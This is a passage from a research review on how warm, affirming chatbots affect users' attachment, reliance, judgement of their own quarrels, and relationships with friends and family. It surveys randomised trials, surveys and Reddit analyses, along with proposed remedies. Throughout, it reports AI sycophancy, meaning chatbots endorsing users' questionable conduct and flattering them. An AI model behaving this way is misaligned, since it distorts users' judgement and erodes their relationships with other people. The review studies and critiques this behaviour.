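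"Dependency" is too strong a word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell by one point counts the same as someone whose liking fell sharply. Participants also had short, scheduled conversations, so they could not lose control of how much they used the chatbot. The trial measured early signs of attachment, and most people who show them may never become dependent.

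### The most appealing dose

More warmth did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues described the effect of dose with a curve of this form:

rating = b₀ + b₁λ + b₂λ² + b₃λ³

The estimated b₁ was positive and b₂ and b₃ were negative, so more warmth raises the predicted rating at first, but the b₂ and b₃ terms increasingly cancel the gain. For example, with an invented intercept of 60 and invented coefficients of 6, −3 and −3, the predicted rating is 54 at λ = −1, 60 at 0, about 62 at 0.5 and 60 again at 1.

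In the trial, engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the trial tested only five values of λ. Kirk and colleagues compare the decline beyond the peak to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have had a hard day may go beyond what people accept from a machine.

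The median 2025 model corresponded to a λ of 0.28, a little below the peak. Among 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a 10-point scale. By our rough calculation, models following that trend would have reached the peak within about seven months. Companies may have departed from that trend since then, but if they tune their models to what users like, they have a reason to stop near the level that also produces the most attachment.

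### Emotional topics and health

The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's style did. The table shows average differences over the month, in points out of 100.

| Outcome | Warm instead of cold version | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (no clear difference) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (no clear difference) | −4.3 |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
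| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The questions on reliance somewhat favour emotional topics. They covered whether people had wanted to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and whether they had used its information or advice. A debate about tax policy gives people little advice to act on. But the gap in reliance also grew, from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth, which the wording of the questions doesn't easily explain. People came to rely more on a chatbot they discussed their problems with, even though they found those conversations less helpful than others found the political ones.

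None of this improved participants' health. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The trial was large enough to rule out all but a very small average effect. Warm versions lifted people's mood slightly more than cold ones right after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. Access to memory affected neither health nor the chatbot's appeal.

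People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (−0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had only one session, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than being directly harmed. This is uncertain because people who sign up for a month of daily sessions may differ from those who sign up for one. Harm also shouldn't be dismissed, because the AI group in the French trial ended up lonelier.

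### What the trial can show about affirmation

The trial can't separate the effect of affirmation from that of the warm versions' jokes, simulated emotion and talk about themselves. However, sycophancy rose steadily with λ in Kirk and colleagues' tests of the model, while attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and then fell. If affirmation were the only cause and more of it always worked better, the warmest version should have produced the most attachment. Either the other features matter, or people distrust a chatbot that affirms them too much, as some participants did when Sun and Wang's chatbot both agreed with them and praised them.

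The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is better evidence on affirmation. In it, affirmation weakened people's preference for taking problems to friends and family, even when the chatbot neither joked nor pretended to have feelings. It is less clear that affirmation alone would make people sad when the conversations end.

### Five days of friendly conversation

A smaller experiment found no increase in dependence. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (Ho, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 52 students in Singapore spent five evenings chatting with ChatGPT as a friend and five evenings writing a journal, for at least five minutes each time. A random draw decided which came first. After each week, students answered 11 questions about dependence on generative AI, such as whether they felt unsettled when they couldn't use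 it.

The students reported about the same dependence after the week with ChatGPT (2.66 out of 5) as after the week of journaling (2.61), although they found AI much more empathetic after chatting with it (67.8 out of 100, against 51.6).

Ho and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

BF₁₀ = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none = 0.21

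The Bayes factor of 0.21 means the data were about 1 / 0.21 = 4.8 times more likely if friendly conversation has no effect on dependence than if it has one. Someone who had considered both hypotheses equally likely should now put the chance of an effect at 17%. However, these figures depend on how large an effect is assumed to be if there is one. Ho and colleagues used their software's default assumption, which gives half of the probability to effects larger than about 0.7 standard deviations. The result is therefore decent evidence against effects that large but much weaker evidence against small ones.

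The confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.18 points on the five-point scale. (The paper prints it beside Cohen's d, but the numbers fit the raw difference.) This is fairly precise for 52 people because each student served as their own comparison. The interval makes an average rise of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation unlikely. It doesn't rule out an effect as large, relative to the length of the scale, as the 2.7-point effect of warmth on reliance in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which would be about 0.11 points here.

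An average can also hide strong reactions in a few people. If two of the 52 students had become two points more dependent and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by only 0.08. Five days may also be too short for dependence to develop. Students who chatted first may have carried some dependence into their journaling week, which would hide an effect.

The scale may be a larger problem because it covers generative AI in general. A student who feels lost without ChatGPT before an essay deadline gets a high score even if she never chats with it as a friend, and five short conversations would hardly change her score. The experiment is therefore reassuring about brief friendly chatting, but it doesn't contradict the changes that Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

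### Need satisfaction, loneliness and dependence

If chatbots meet emotional needs, the people whose needs they meet best may also find them hardest to give up. For *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China recruited through online communities for users of AI companions. People who felt more autonomy, competence and relatedness when talking with their companion also reported more dependence (r = 0.53). So did people who found the companion more human-like (r = 0.56).

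Some of this correlation comes from overlap between the questions. One of the six statements on dependence was that the companion really understands the user as a person, which is closer to perceived responsiveness than to dependence. The statements on human-likeness also covered whether the companion understood the user's emotions, and those on need satisfaction covered whether users felt accepted. A contented user who opens the app once a week could agree with all of these. Other statements in the dependence measure do describe dependence, such as those about failed attempts to cut down and feeling anxious without access.

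Liu and colleagues also expected the link between need satisfaction and dependence to be stronger among lonelier people, who have fewer other ways to meet those needs. In the whole sample, it was (a standardised slope of 0.41, against 0.23 among less lonely users). But the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant among the 583 people who mainly used one of the five named companion platforms. It came largely from the 83 people who used other products. Loneliness itself had almost no link with dependence once the analysis accounted for need satisfaction and human-likeness.

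The survey also can't establish what came first, since people who already depend on a companion may describe it more generously.

Using AI for company and depending on it can be linked to loneliness in different ways. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou. The 168 who used AI for company were less lonely than the others, especially if they had few human contacts. But among those users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. Both findings are only correlations.

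### Grief after an update

When a company suddenly removes a chatbot's personality, researchers can see how users react to losing it. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* in which De Freitas and colleagues used 54,861 Reddit posts to examine two such cases. The first was Replika's removal of erotic role-play in February 2023, and the second was the arrival of GPT-5 in August 2025, which reportedly made ChatGPT colder and less sycophantic. The researchers compared posts from the 30 days before and after each update.

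| Update | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Posts about attachment-related loss that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, 2023 | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Some users described their chatbot as "gone" or as having become someone else. The change was larger for Replika, which its maker markets for close relationships. ChatGPT users also grieved, even though ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant and OpenAI had announced the new model in advance.

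The timing makes it very likely that the updates caused the change in the forums. People with a complaint are more likely to post, so the forum data don't establish that a third of ChatGPT users were upset. Negative posts can also be about bugs or the loss of a paid feature. The mentions of mental health are words such as "depressed" or "can't cope", not diagnoses. De Freitas told Boles that unusual users, perhaps with fewer offline friends, may account for part of the result, although he suspects that the design of the apps contributes too.

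In the ChatGPT case, users lost some of the warmth and agreement they were used to. They lost other things at the same time, such as a familiar way of writing, so their grief can't be attributed to the loss of affirmation alone.

How people react also seems to depend on how they explain the change. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied online communities of companion users and found that it mattered whom users held responsible, how final the loss seemed, and how human they considered the companion. For instance, a man who thinks the company has silenced his companion might campaign to get her back, while one who thinks she no longer exists might mourn.

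### Attachment or addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call these reactions. According to the 2026 review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, many treat heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, like gambling addiction. They look for signs such as salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it) and withdrawal. But addiction to social chatbots is not an official diagnosis.

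The best case for calling chatbot reliance an addiction comes from people who describe their own use that way. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries and found symptoms that match the research on addiction. They distinguish people who escape into role-play, people who treat a chatbot as a companion, and people who can't stop asking it questions. The psychiatric viewpoint *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) also proposes an addiction framework, citing early clinical observations that intensive use may destabilise vulnerable people. Neither source shows how common such cases are.

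Questionnaires don't settle whether reliance on a chatbot is an addiction, because researchers often adapt them from scales for social media or smartphone addiction. People will answer questions about withdrawal and craving even if addiction isn't the best explanation of their behaviour. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* adds that such scales may not distinguish emotional from functional dependence. A programmer who can't finish her work when the chatbot is down may report something that looks like withdrawal, although she only misses a tool. Other scales measure strong attachment but include no questions about signs of dependence.

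Kirk and colleagues' results only partly fit the addiction model. Wanting rose while liking fell, as in addiction, but their highest dose of warmth reduced attachment, whereas a higher dose of a drug usually increases dependence. This comparison is loose because "dose" in their trial means how warm the chatbot is, not how much time people spend with it, so the result doesn't show that more use reduces attachment. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be more dependent on it, but this is only a correlation.

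"Attachment" explains the grief after updates better. A smoker whose brand disappears can buy another, but many ChatGPT users mourned even though they had a capable replacement. They seem to have wanted a particular partner. The word also doesn't imply that anything is wrong. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI can make people feel more secure and therefore more resilient, and that the danger is what the company may do to the product.

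Attachment is a poor description of someone who repeatedly deletes and reinstalls an app. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026) proposes measuring the strength of the bond separately from how much trouble a person has adapting when it changes. A widow might feel very close to her chatbot companion and recover from an update within days, while someone with a weaker bond might stop sleeping. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, and researchers would have to show that difficulty adapting predicts lasting distress better than bond strength does.

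Most users in these studies rely on a chatbot without being addicted to it. They turn to it for support and would be a little sorry to lose it. "Addiction" may describe the smaller number who keep trying to stop, fail, and suffer as a result, but the trials could not detect them because researchers decided how much participants talked to the chatbot. A better test would give people free access to a warm or a cold chatbot for several months, then pay them to go without it for a week and record who uses it anyway.

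## What affirmation does to judgement and to relationships with other people

Many of the problems people bring to a chatbot involve somebody else. If a woman calls her friend selfish and leaves their group chat, and a chatbot tells her she was right, she may feel surer of herself and less inclined to apologise and make up. After many such conversations, she may also come to find her friends less understanding than the chatbot. Researchers have tested both possibilities, and the size of the effect on judgement depends heavily on what the comparison group read.

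### Being right and making up

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined being a person in a dispute adapted from Reddit, where users had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants did not know about this judgement. They read a reply that either endorsed the person's actions or disapproved of them, and then wrote a message to the other party. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they would be to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour.

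In the third experiment, people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with either an affirming or a disapproving chatbot. The affirming chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows the estimated effect of affirming replies compared with disapproving ones, in points on the seven-point scale.

| What participants did | Number of people | Conviction of being right | Willingness to repair | Likelihood of asking the same adviser again |
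|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Read a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Discussed a conflict of their own | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts. Someone who quarrelled with his brother last year has had months to form an opinion, so one reply is less likely to change his view than that of someone who knows only a few lines about an imagined dispute. The effect on willingness to repair a real relationship is also fairly uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.75 to −0.22.

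All of these outcomes are judgements or intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised to anyone. The closest measure of behaviour is the messages people wrote in the imagined disputes. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an affirming one.

In the live conversations, people also rated the affirming chatbot's replies as better (by 0.46 points) and had more trust in its ability (0.43) and integrity (0.45). Although the paper's title mentions "dependence", the experiments measured only how likely people thought they were to ask the same adviser again. This measures intention to rely on the chatbot, not whether anyone would be distressed without it.

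A warm, human-like style made no detectable difference to how right people felt they were or how willing they were to reconcile. In Telari and colleagues' experiments, a warm style did make people feel closer to a chatbot. So a chatbot's tone may mainly affect how people feel about it, while its verdict on their behaviour affects how they judge that behaviour themselves.

Labelling a reply as written by a human or an AI had a similarly limited effect. People trusted a reply more, especially its integrity (by 1.09 points), when they thought a human had written it, and they were more likely to want that adviser's help again. But the label did not detectably change how much the reply swayed their judgement, so people can be sceptical of AI advice in general and still accept an AI's conclusion about their own quarrel.

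The adviser had more influence on participants who considered it more objective. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, people rated the affirming and disapproving chatbots as equally objective, which suggests that they could not tell when a chatbot was too agreeable. One reason may be that the models rarely wrote "you are right". For example, when someone had spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed, one model called this unconventional and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. This fits Sun's argument that agreement is harder to detect in a neutral tone.

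But equal ratings for objectivity don't prove that people failed to notice the agreement. A man who already thinks he treated his sister fairly will probably regard a reply that agrees with him as accurate. He can notice that the chatbot agreed with him and still think the agreement was justified.

### Whether affirmation or disapproval changes people's minds

The experiments by Cheng and colleagues can't show how much of the difference comes from affirmation, because they compared affirming replies with disapproving ones. We calculate from their reported percentages that people who discussed their own conflicts rated themselves at about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval. If they would have rated themselves at 4.9 without any reply, affirmation added 0.3 points and disapproval removed 0.7, but if they would have rated themselves at 4.3, affirmation added 0.9 and disapproval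 removed 0.1.

The live conversations also lack an outside verdict on who was at fault. Some participants may have behaved well in the conflict they described, and a chatbot that disapproved of them would then have made their judgement worse. The imagined disputes don't have this problem, since the Reddit community had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people on interpersonal conflicts. After one conversation, participants who had used the affirming chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no worse at taking that person's perspective. If about half the participants used each chatbot, the experiment would probably have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

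The two sets of results are compatible partly because the questions differed. For example, a woman can become surer that she was right to leave a party early without blaming the host more. Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, and suggested that this might make people less willing to make up with that person. The result for perspective-taking counts against this explanation, because people who used the neutral chatbot did not take the other person's perspective more, even though it was designed to present several perspectives.

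In their longer experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to an affirming chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The topics were questionable choices, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

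People who used the affirming chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people who used the neutral one. This suggests that challenge makes people less certain and that affirmation adds little certainty. Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that their more sycophantic chatbot did not push people detectably further towards their first inclination than having no chatbot did.

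The difference may also be small because people often take a neutral reply as approval, as Cheng and colleagues found. A group that described a conflict and got no reply would help to settle this. The three-week experiment had a group without a chatbot, but its members answered questions only at the beginning and end, so they gave no certainty ratings to compare with those made after each conversation.

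Affirmation can do harm when it replaces criticism, even if it adds little certainty. For example, a man might ask an affirming chatbot about skipping his brother's wedding instead of asking a frank friend, who would have told him to apologise. Cheng and colleagues' estimates apply to him because they compare affirmation with disapproval. The comparison with a neutral reply is probably more informative for someone whose friends always take her side, or who would have asked nobody.

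The three-week experiment also found no general change in character. Intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one's own views may be wrong, was almost the same in the affirming and neutral chatbot groups (d = 0.01). By our rough calculation from the group sizes, a difference larger than d = 0.2 in either direction is unlikely. People with the affirming chatbot did not rate themselves more favourably compared with the average person (d = 0.06). They rated themselves slightly more favourably compared with particular people in their lives, but this could be due to chance (d = 0.11, p = 0.08).

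Jurafsky, senior author on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, told Stanford that sycophancy makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". This describes a lasting change in a person, but the experiments showed only that people judged one dispute differently just after reading about it or discussing it. Three weeks of affirmation did not make people less humble than three weeks of neutral advice did.

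### The next conversation with a friend

Affirmation may affect relationships even when it doesn't change anyone's view of a quarrel. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name someone they would normally ask for advice, such as a friend, partner or relative. Participants discussed the situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, then imagined having the same conversation with the person they named.

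Compared with the neutral group, people who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18, p = 0.03) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26, p = 0.002). The first effect is small. A random person from the affirming group would expect to need more effort than a random person from the neutral group about 55% of the time.

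People may expect talking to another person to take more effort because they compare it with talking to a chatbot. For example, a chatbot might agree with a woman's account of a dispute at work after a few messages. Her sister would ask who else was in the meeting, compare the dispute with one last year and perhaps defend the boss. Talking to her sister now seems like more work than it did before, even though her sister hasn't changed.

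Feeling that one has talked enough is harder to evaluate. Someone who has told a chatbot about a minor worry may just be finished with it, and her sister may be glad to hear about something else. But if the worry is serious and she doesn't tell her sister, she may miss advice that only someone who knows her could give. The two may also miss a chance to become closer, since the intimacy process model holds that people become close by confiding in each other.

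Both effects were slightly larger when participants had named a friend or relative (d = 0.21 for effort and 0.29 for having talked enough) than overall. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that affirming chatbots may compete less with some relationships, such as romantic ones, than with others, but the differences are too small to conclude much from. The effects did not detectably vary with how close participants felt to the person they had named.

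The experiment measured only expectations. Shi and colleagues found that people expect human strangers to be more judgemental than they turn out to be, so the expected effort could also be wrong. A woman who expects a call to her sister to take effort may find it easy, and the expectation does harm only if it stops her from ringing.

### Three weeks of affirming advice

The three-week experiment tested whether such expectations change how people view their real relationships. Every week, participants rated how satisfied they were with their social interactions. The average was 5.51 out of 7 with the affirming chatbot and 5.70 with the neutral one (d = 0.20, adjusted p = 0.022). Time spent with other people did not differ detectably (d = −0.03).

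Both averages are well above the middle of the scale, so people who used the affirming chatbot were still fairly satisfied with their social lives. The measure was exploratory, though Ibrahim and colleagues had listed it before the experiment began, so the result deserves less confidence than a test of one of their main predictions would.

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that perceptions changed and behaviour did not, because time with others stayed the same. But people can treat each other differently without changing how much time they spend together. The affirming chatbot's advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user, and participants who received it reported stronger intentions to act on it. If a man follows advice to refuse his neighbour a favour, their next conversation may actually be less pleasant. The experiment with 1,099 people tested whether affirmation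 increases blame after one conversation, but not what happens when people act on affirming advice for weeks.

The shift away from asking friends and family for advice was small. It appeared early and lasted all three weeks, so the experiment gives little reason to expect it to keep growing. People with weak social ties were not more affected than others.

Participants felt increasingly understood by the chatbot over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the affirming version. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, perceived understanding fell from week to week. The results may differ because Kirk and colleagues used a weaker model or because half of their participants were debating policy.

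The study's topics invited bad advice, so the difference between an affirming and a neutral chatbot was probably larger than in everyday use. But many current chatbots, unlike those in the study, remember earlier conversations. Memory often makes models more sycophantic, so people who use these chatbots at home may get more affirmation than the participants did.

### Why the mediation shares overlap

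Ibrahim and colleagues attributed 59% of the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice to feeling understood, but their shares for feeling understood, helpfulness and positive mood add up to more than 100%. In a simple invented example, the shares add up to exactly 100%. Suppose affirmation makes people feel 1 point more understood and find the conversation 1 point more helpful, and each point adds 0.2 to their preference for the chatbot. The total effect is 0.4, and the two changes each account for half of it.

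Now suppose that, among people with the same chatbot, those who feel 1 point more understood also tend to find the conversation half a point more helpful. An analysis that includes only feeling understood can't separate the two, so it credits each point with its own 0.2 and half of the 0.2 that comes from helpfulness:

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

The apparent share is then 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%. If the overlap runs equally in the other direction, an analysis of helpfulness alone also gives 75%, and the two shares total 150%. An analysis that included both feelings would recover the true share of 50% for each. The 59% is therefore best read as the combined share for feeling understood and whatever tends to accompany it.

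### Feeling understood by a chatbot and by people

For satisfaction with other people, Ibrahim and colleagues examined a comparison that participants might make between the chatbot and the people they know:

gap = feeling understood by people − feeling understood by the chatbot

People who used the affirming chatbot felt nearly as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap averaged 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot (d = 0.25). It was smaller mostly because people felt better understood by the affirming chatbot, as affirmation did not detectably change how understood they felt by others (d = −0.08).

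The narrower gap accounted for 0.079 points of the fall in satisfaction:

0.079 / 0.19 = 0.42

The paper gives 41%, and the small difference comes from rounding. Feeling understood by the chatbot did not by itself explain the fall in satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people became less satisfied because the chatbot came so close to the people they know. For example, a husband who listens reasonably well may seem less attentive once a chatbot listens almost as well at any hour.

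However, the gap could produce this result even if nobody made such a comparison. If satisfaction depended only on how understood people feel by friends and family, those who feel poorly understood by them would have both a small gap and low satisfaction, whichever chatbot they used. Affirmation also makes the gap smaller, but by raising the chatbot's rating. The analysis multiplies these two links, so it would attribute part of the fall in satisfaction to the gap even though the chatbot's rating had no effect on satisfaction.

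This alternative also fits the finding that feeling understood by the chatbot explained nothing by itself. It makes the explanation for the fall in satisfaction less certain and leaves room for others, such as the effects of acting on self-centred advice. It doesn't cast doubt on the fall itself, which Ibrahim and colleagues measured between randomly assigned groups.

### Time with other people

News reports have made stronger claims about relationships outside the chat. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes *The Dual Impact of AI Emotional Intelligence on Users*, a paper in *Psychology & Marketing* by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria. The researchers began with public comments about Replika, in which some users said they felt less stressed and others said they had little time or desire left for their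 friends.

The researchers then had 167 university students read about a chatbot that was either empathetic and expressive or generic and robotic. Students who read about the empathetic one rated psychological well-being higher and social well-being, which covers relationships with friends, family and the community, lower. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both differences. In an experiment with 350 other students, both differences grew when participants imagined the chatbot sitting beside them in augmented reality, which places digital images in a view of the real room.

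The headline about damage to offline connections goes well beyond this evidence. Petrova's earlier article, *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties* (2026), explains that the students imagined feeling lonely and rated the well-being they would expect after the conversation, so the experiments could not show whether friendships weakened. They show that students believe an empathetic chatbot would make them feel better and less connected to others, a belief that may reflect what they have heard about such apps. The empathetic chatbot also differed in its use of emoticons and emotional language, so the effect of affirmation alone is unclear.

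There is better evidence that AI use in general reduces contact with people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations.

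| Outcome | Difference for the two-week group |
|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 |
| Social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 (could be due to chance) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | −0.16 |

People who gave up AI for two weeks did not work detectably more or less, so their extra social contact doesn't seem to have replaced work. About 8% of their written comments mentioned asking other people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. These requests can lead to conversations that a chatbot's quick answer would have prevented. About 42% of the comments described better social interactions, and about as many described little or no change.

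Participants knew that they had given up AI, and some may have socialised more because they thought that was the purpose of the break. Those who kept to the two-week break also received $80, against $5.71 for the one-day group. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%, against 14% of the two-week group), which can distort a comparison, although Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates after adjusting for it. Heavy daily users benefited no more than light users, although they should have gained the most if AI mainly took up time that people would have spent with others. People who had used ChatGPT for longer did benefit more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking others.

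These results are compatible with the unchanged social time in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. That experiment compared two chatbots that people used for about the same amount of time, so any time with other people lost to both chatbots would not appear as a difference between them. The same applies to Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, in which the assigned conditions made no significant difference to how much people socialised.

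Affirmation probably contributed little to the changes that Zhao and colleagues found. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. The convenience of the answers seems a more likely cause. A less affirming chatbot might leave people more satisfied with their friends, but they would still get practical answers from it, such as recipes, before they thought of calling anyone.

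## Ways to keep the support and limit reliance

Companies could offer several styles of chatbot and let users decide how affirming they want theirs to be. To test what people would choose, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 American adults to describe a personal situation and discuss it with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. The chatbots appeared in random order as Model A, B and C, and each conversation lasted only three turns. Participants then chose the one they would most like to continue talking to.

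People chose the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. We calculate from the reported test statistic that the other two got about 25% and 20% of the choices, but we can't tell which got more. People who chose the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

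Letting people choose among chatbot styles may do little to limit reliance, because many will pick the one that makes them feel most understood. In the three-week experiment, that feeling went along with the shift away from friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that style options alone are unlikely to be enough.

That is plausible, but this experiment had no comparison group of users who weren't given a choice. If most chatbots already affirm people, a menu that leads 45% of users to pick something else would reduce affirmation overall. Labels could also matter, since people may enjoy a chatbot that agrees with them and still not select an option called "always takes your side".

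### Less affirmation by default

A company could also make its standard chatbot less affirming, which is the measure with the best evidence from users. In the three-week experiment, people with the neutral chatbot felt less understood, but they had a stronger preference for getting advice from friends and family and were more satisfied with their social lives. Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference in emotional well-being between the affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, so people seem to have lost some comfort in the moment but did not end up worse off.

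Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed that people like affirmation, so a company that made its chatbot neutral might lose users to a competitor whose chatbot still affirmed them.

A gentler approach is to validate the feeling without endorsing the action. A chatbot could tell the woman whose friend cancelled dinner that her hurt is understandable, and then ask what might explain three cancellations in a month. She would still have reason to feel understood, but the chatbot would not have told her she was right to leave the group chat.

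None of the experiments described so far isolates this approach. The neutral replies in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments probably lacked both sympathy and agreement. Cheng and colleagues' disapproving chatbot criticised people. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, it told a user that excluding a sibling was unjustified. Pulipaka and colleagues got Gemini to agree less without ignoring people's feelings, but their users were simulated.

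OpenAI already trains ChatGPT to acknowledge the feelings of people with delusions without affirming their false beliefs. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the example of a user who thinks aircraft are putting thoughts into his head. The model acknowledges that he is scared and then tells him no aircraft can do this. This is harder when a user describes a quarrel, because the chatbot has heard only one side and often can't know who is right. Some users may also take sympathy as approval, as they do with neutral replies.

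An experiment could compare chatbot replies that offer sympathy alone, sympathy with endorsement, or neither. If sympathy alone made people feel nearly as well understood as sympathy with endorsement did, and left them as willing to apologise as replies with neither did, companies could drop the endorsement and keep much of the support.

### Turning statements into questions

Another way to reduce affirmation is to hide the user's preferred answer from the model. Writing "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" reveals much more about that preference than asking whether they do.

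In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and turned each into ten matching statements. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all the questions and statements. Two models graded every reply from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, but replies to statements showed more, especially when the user sounded certain or wrote in the first person.

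The researchers then tried three remedies on the statements. They told the model not to be sycophantic, told it to rewrite the statement as a question before answering, or had a separate model do the rewriting. For each they estimated a coefficient, β, where a lower number means less sycophancy. The difference between two coefficients can be converted into a ratio of odds. For rewriting by a separate model, compared with no remedy, this gives:

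e^(−0.55 − 1.13) = e^(−1.68) ≈ 0.19

So the odds that a reply scored above any given level of sycophancy were about a fifth of what they were without a remedy.

| Remedy | β | Odds of a higher sycophancy score, compared with no remedy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.13 | 1 |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Same model rewrites the statement | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Separate model rewrites the statement | −0.55 | 0.19 |

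These reductions are large in relative terms but started from a low level, with a median score of 1 out of 15 across all replies. The statements were also about general claims, not the user's own conduct. People who describe a quarrel usually do ask a question, such as "Was I right?", but the rest of their message shows what they hope to hear, and models still side with them.

One Reddit user quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* noticed the same problem. When the user asked whether bananas are an allergen and mentioned feeling unwell after eating one, the reply leaned heavily towards an allergy. The user now asks about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas and gets a more balanced answer, but that question leaves out the symptom, which a doctor would most want to know about. Rewriting a message about a marriage in the same way could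 leave out something equally important.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) may offer a way to reduce sycophancy without changing the user's message. Models were asked to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, which still responded to real evidence. Simply telling the models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired.

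Both papers tested models, not people. Dubois and colleagues warn that reducing sycophancy too aggressively could make a chatbot seem less empathetic when someone needs support, but neither experiment can show how often that would happen.

### User control over empathy

Some people want sympathy after a funeral and blunt criticism of a business plan, so letting users adjust a chatbot's empathy seems sensible. Many ChatGPT users already try to do this with custom instructions, which came up in about 8% of the Reddit discussions in the study of sycophancy. One user had told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and liked its gentle corrections. Others thought such instructions made the model less intelligent, and some learned to skip the compliments.

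Such a control might change the chatbot's tone but not how readily it agrees with the user. A user who turned empathy down might get the same approval in less warm language and trust it more, as Sun and Wang's results suggest. Separate controls for warmth and agreement would avoid this if the model could adjust one without changing the other.

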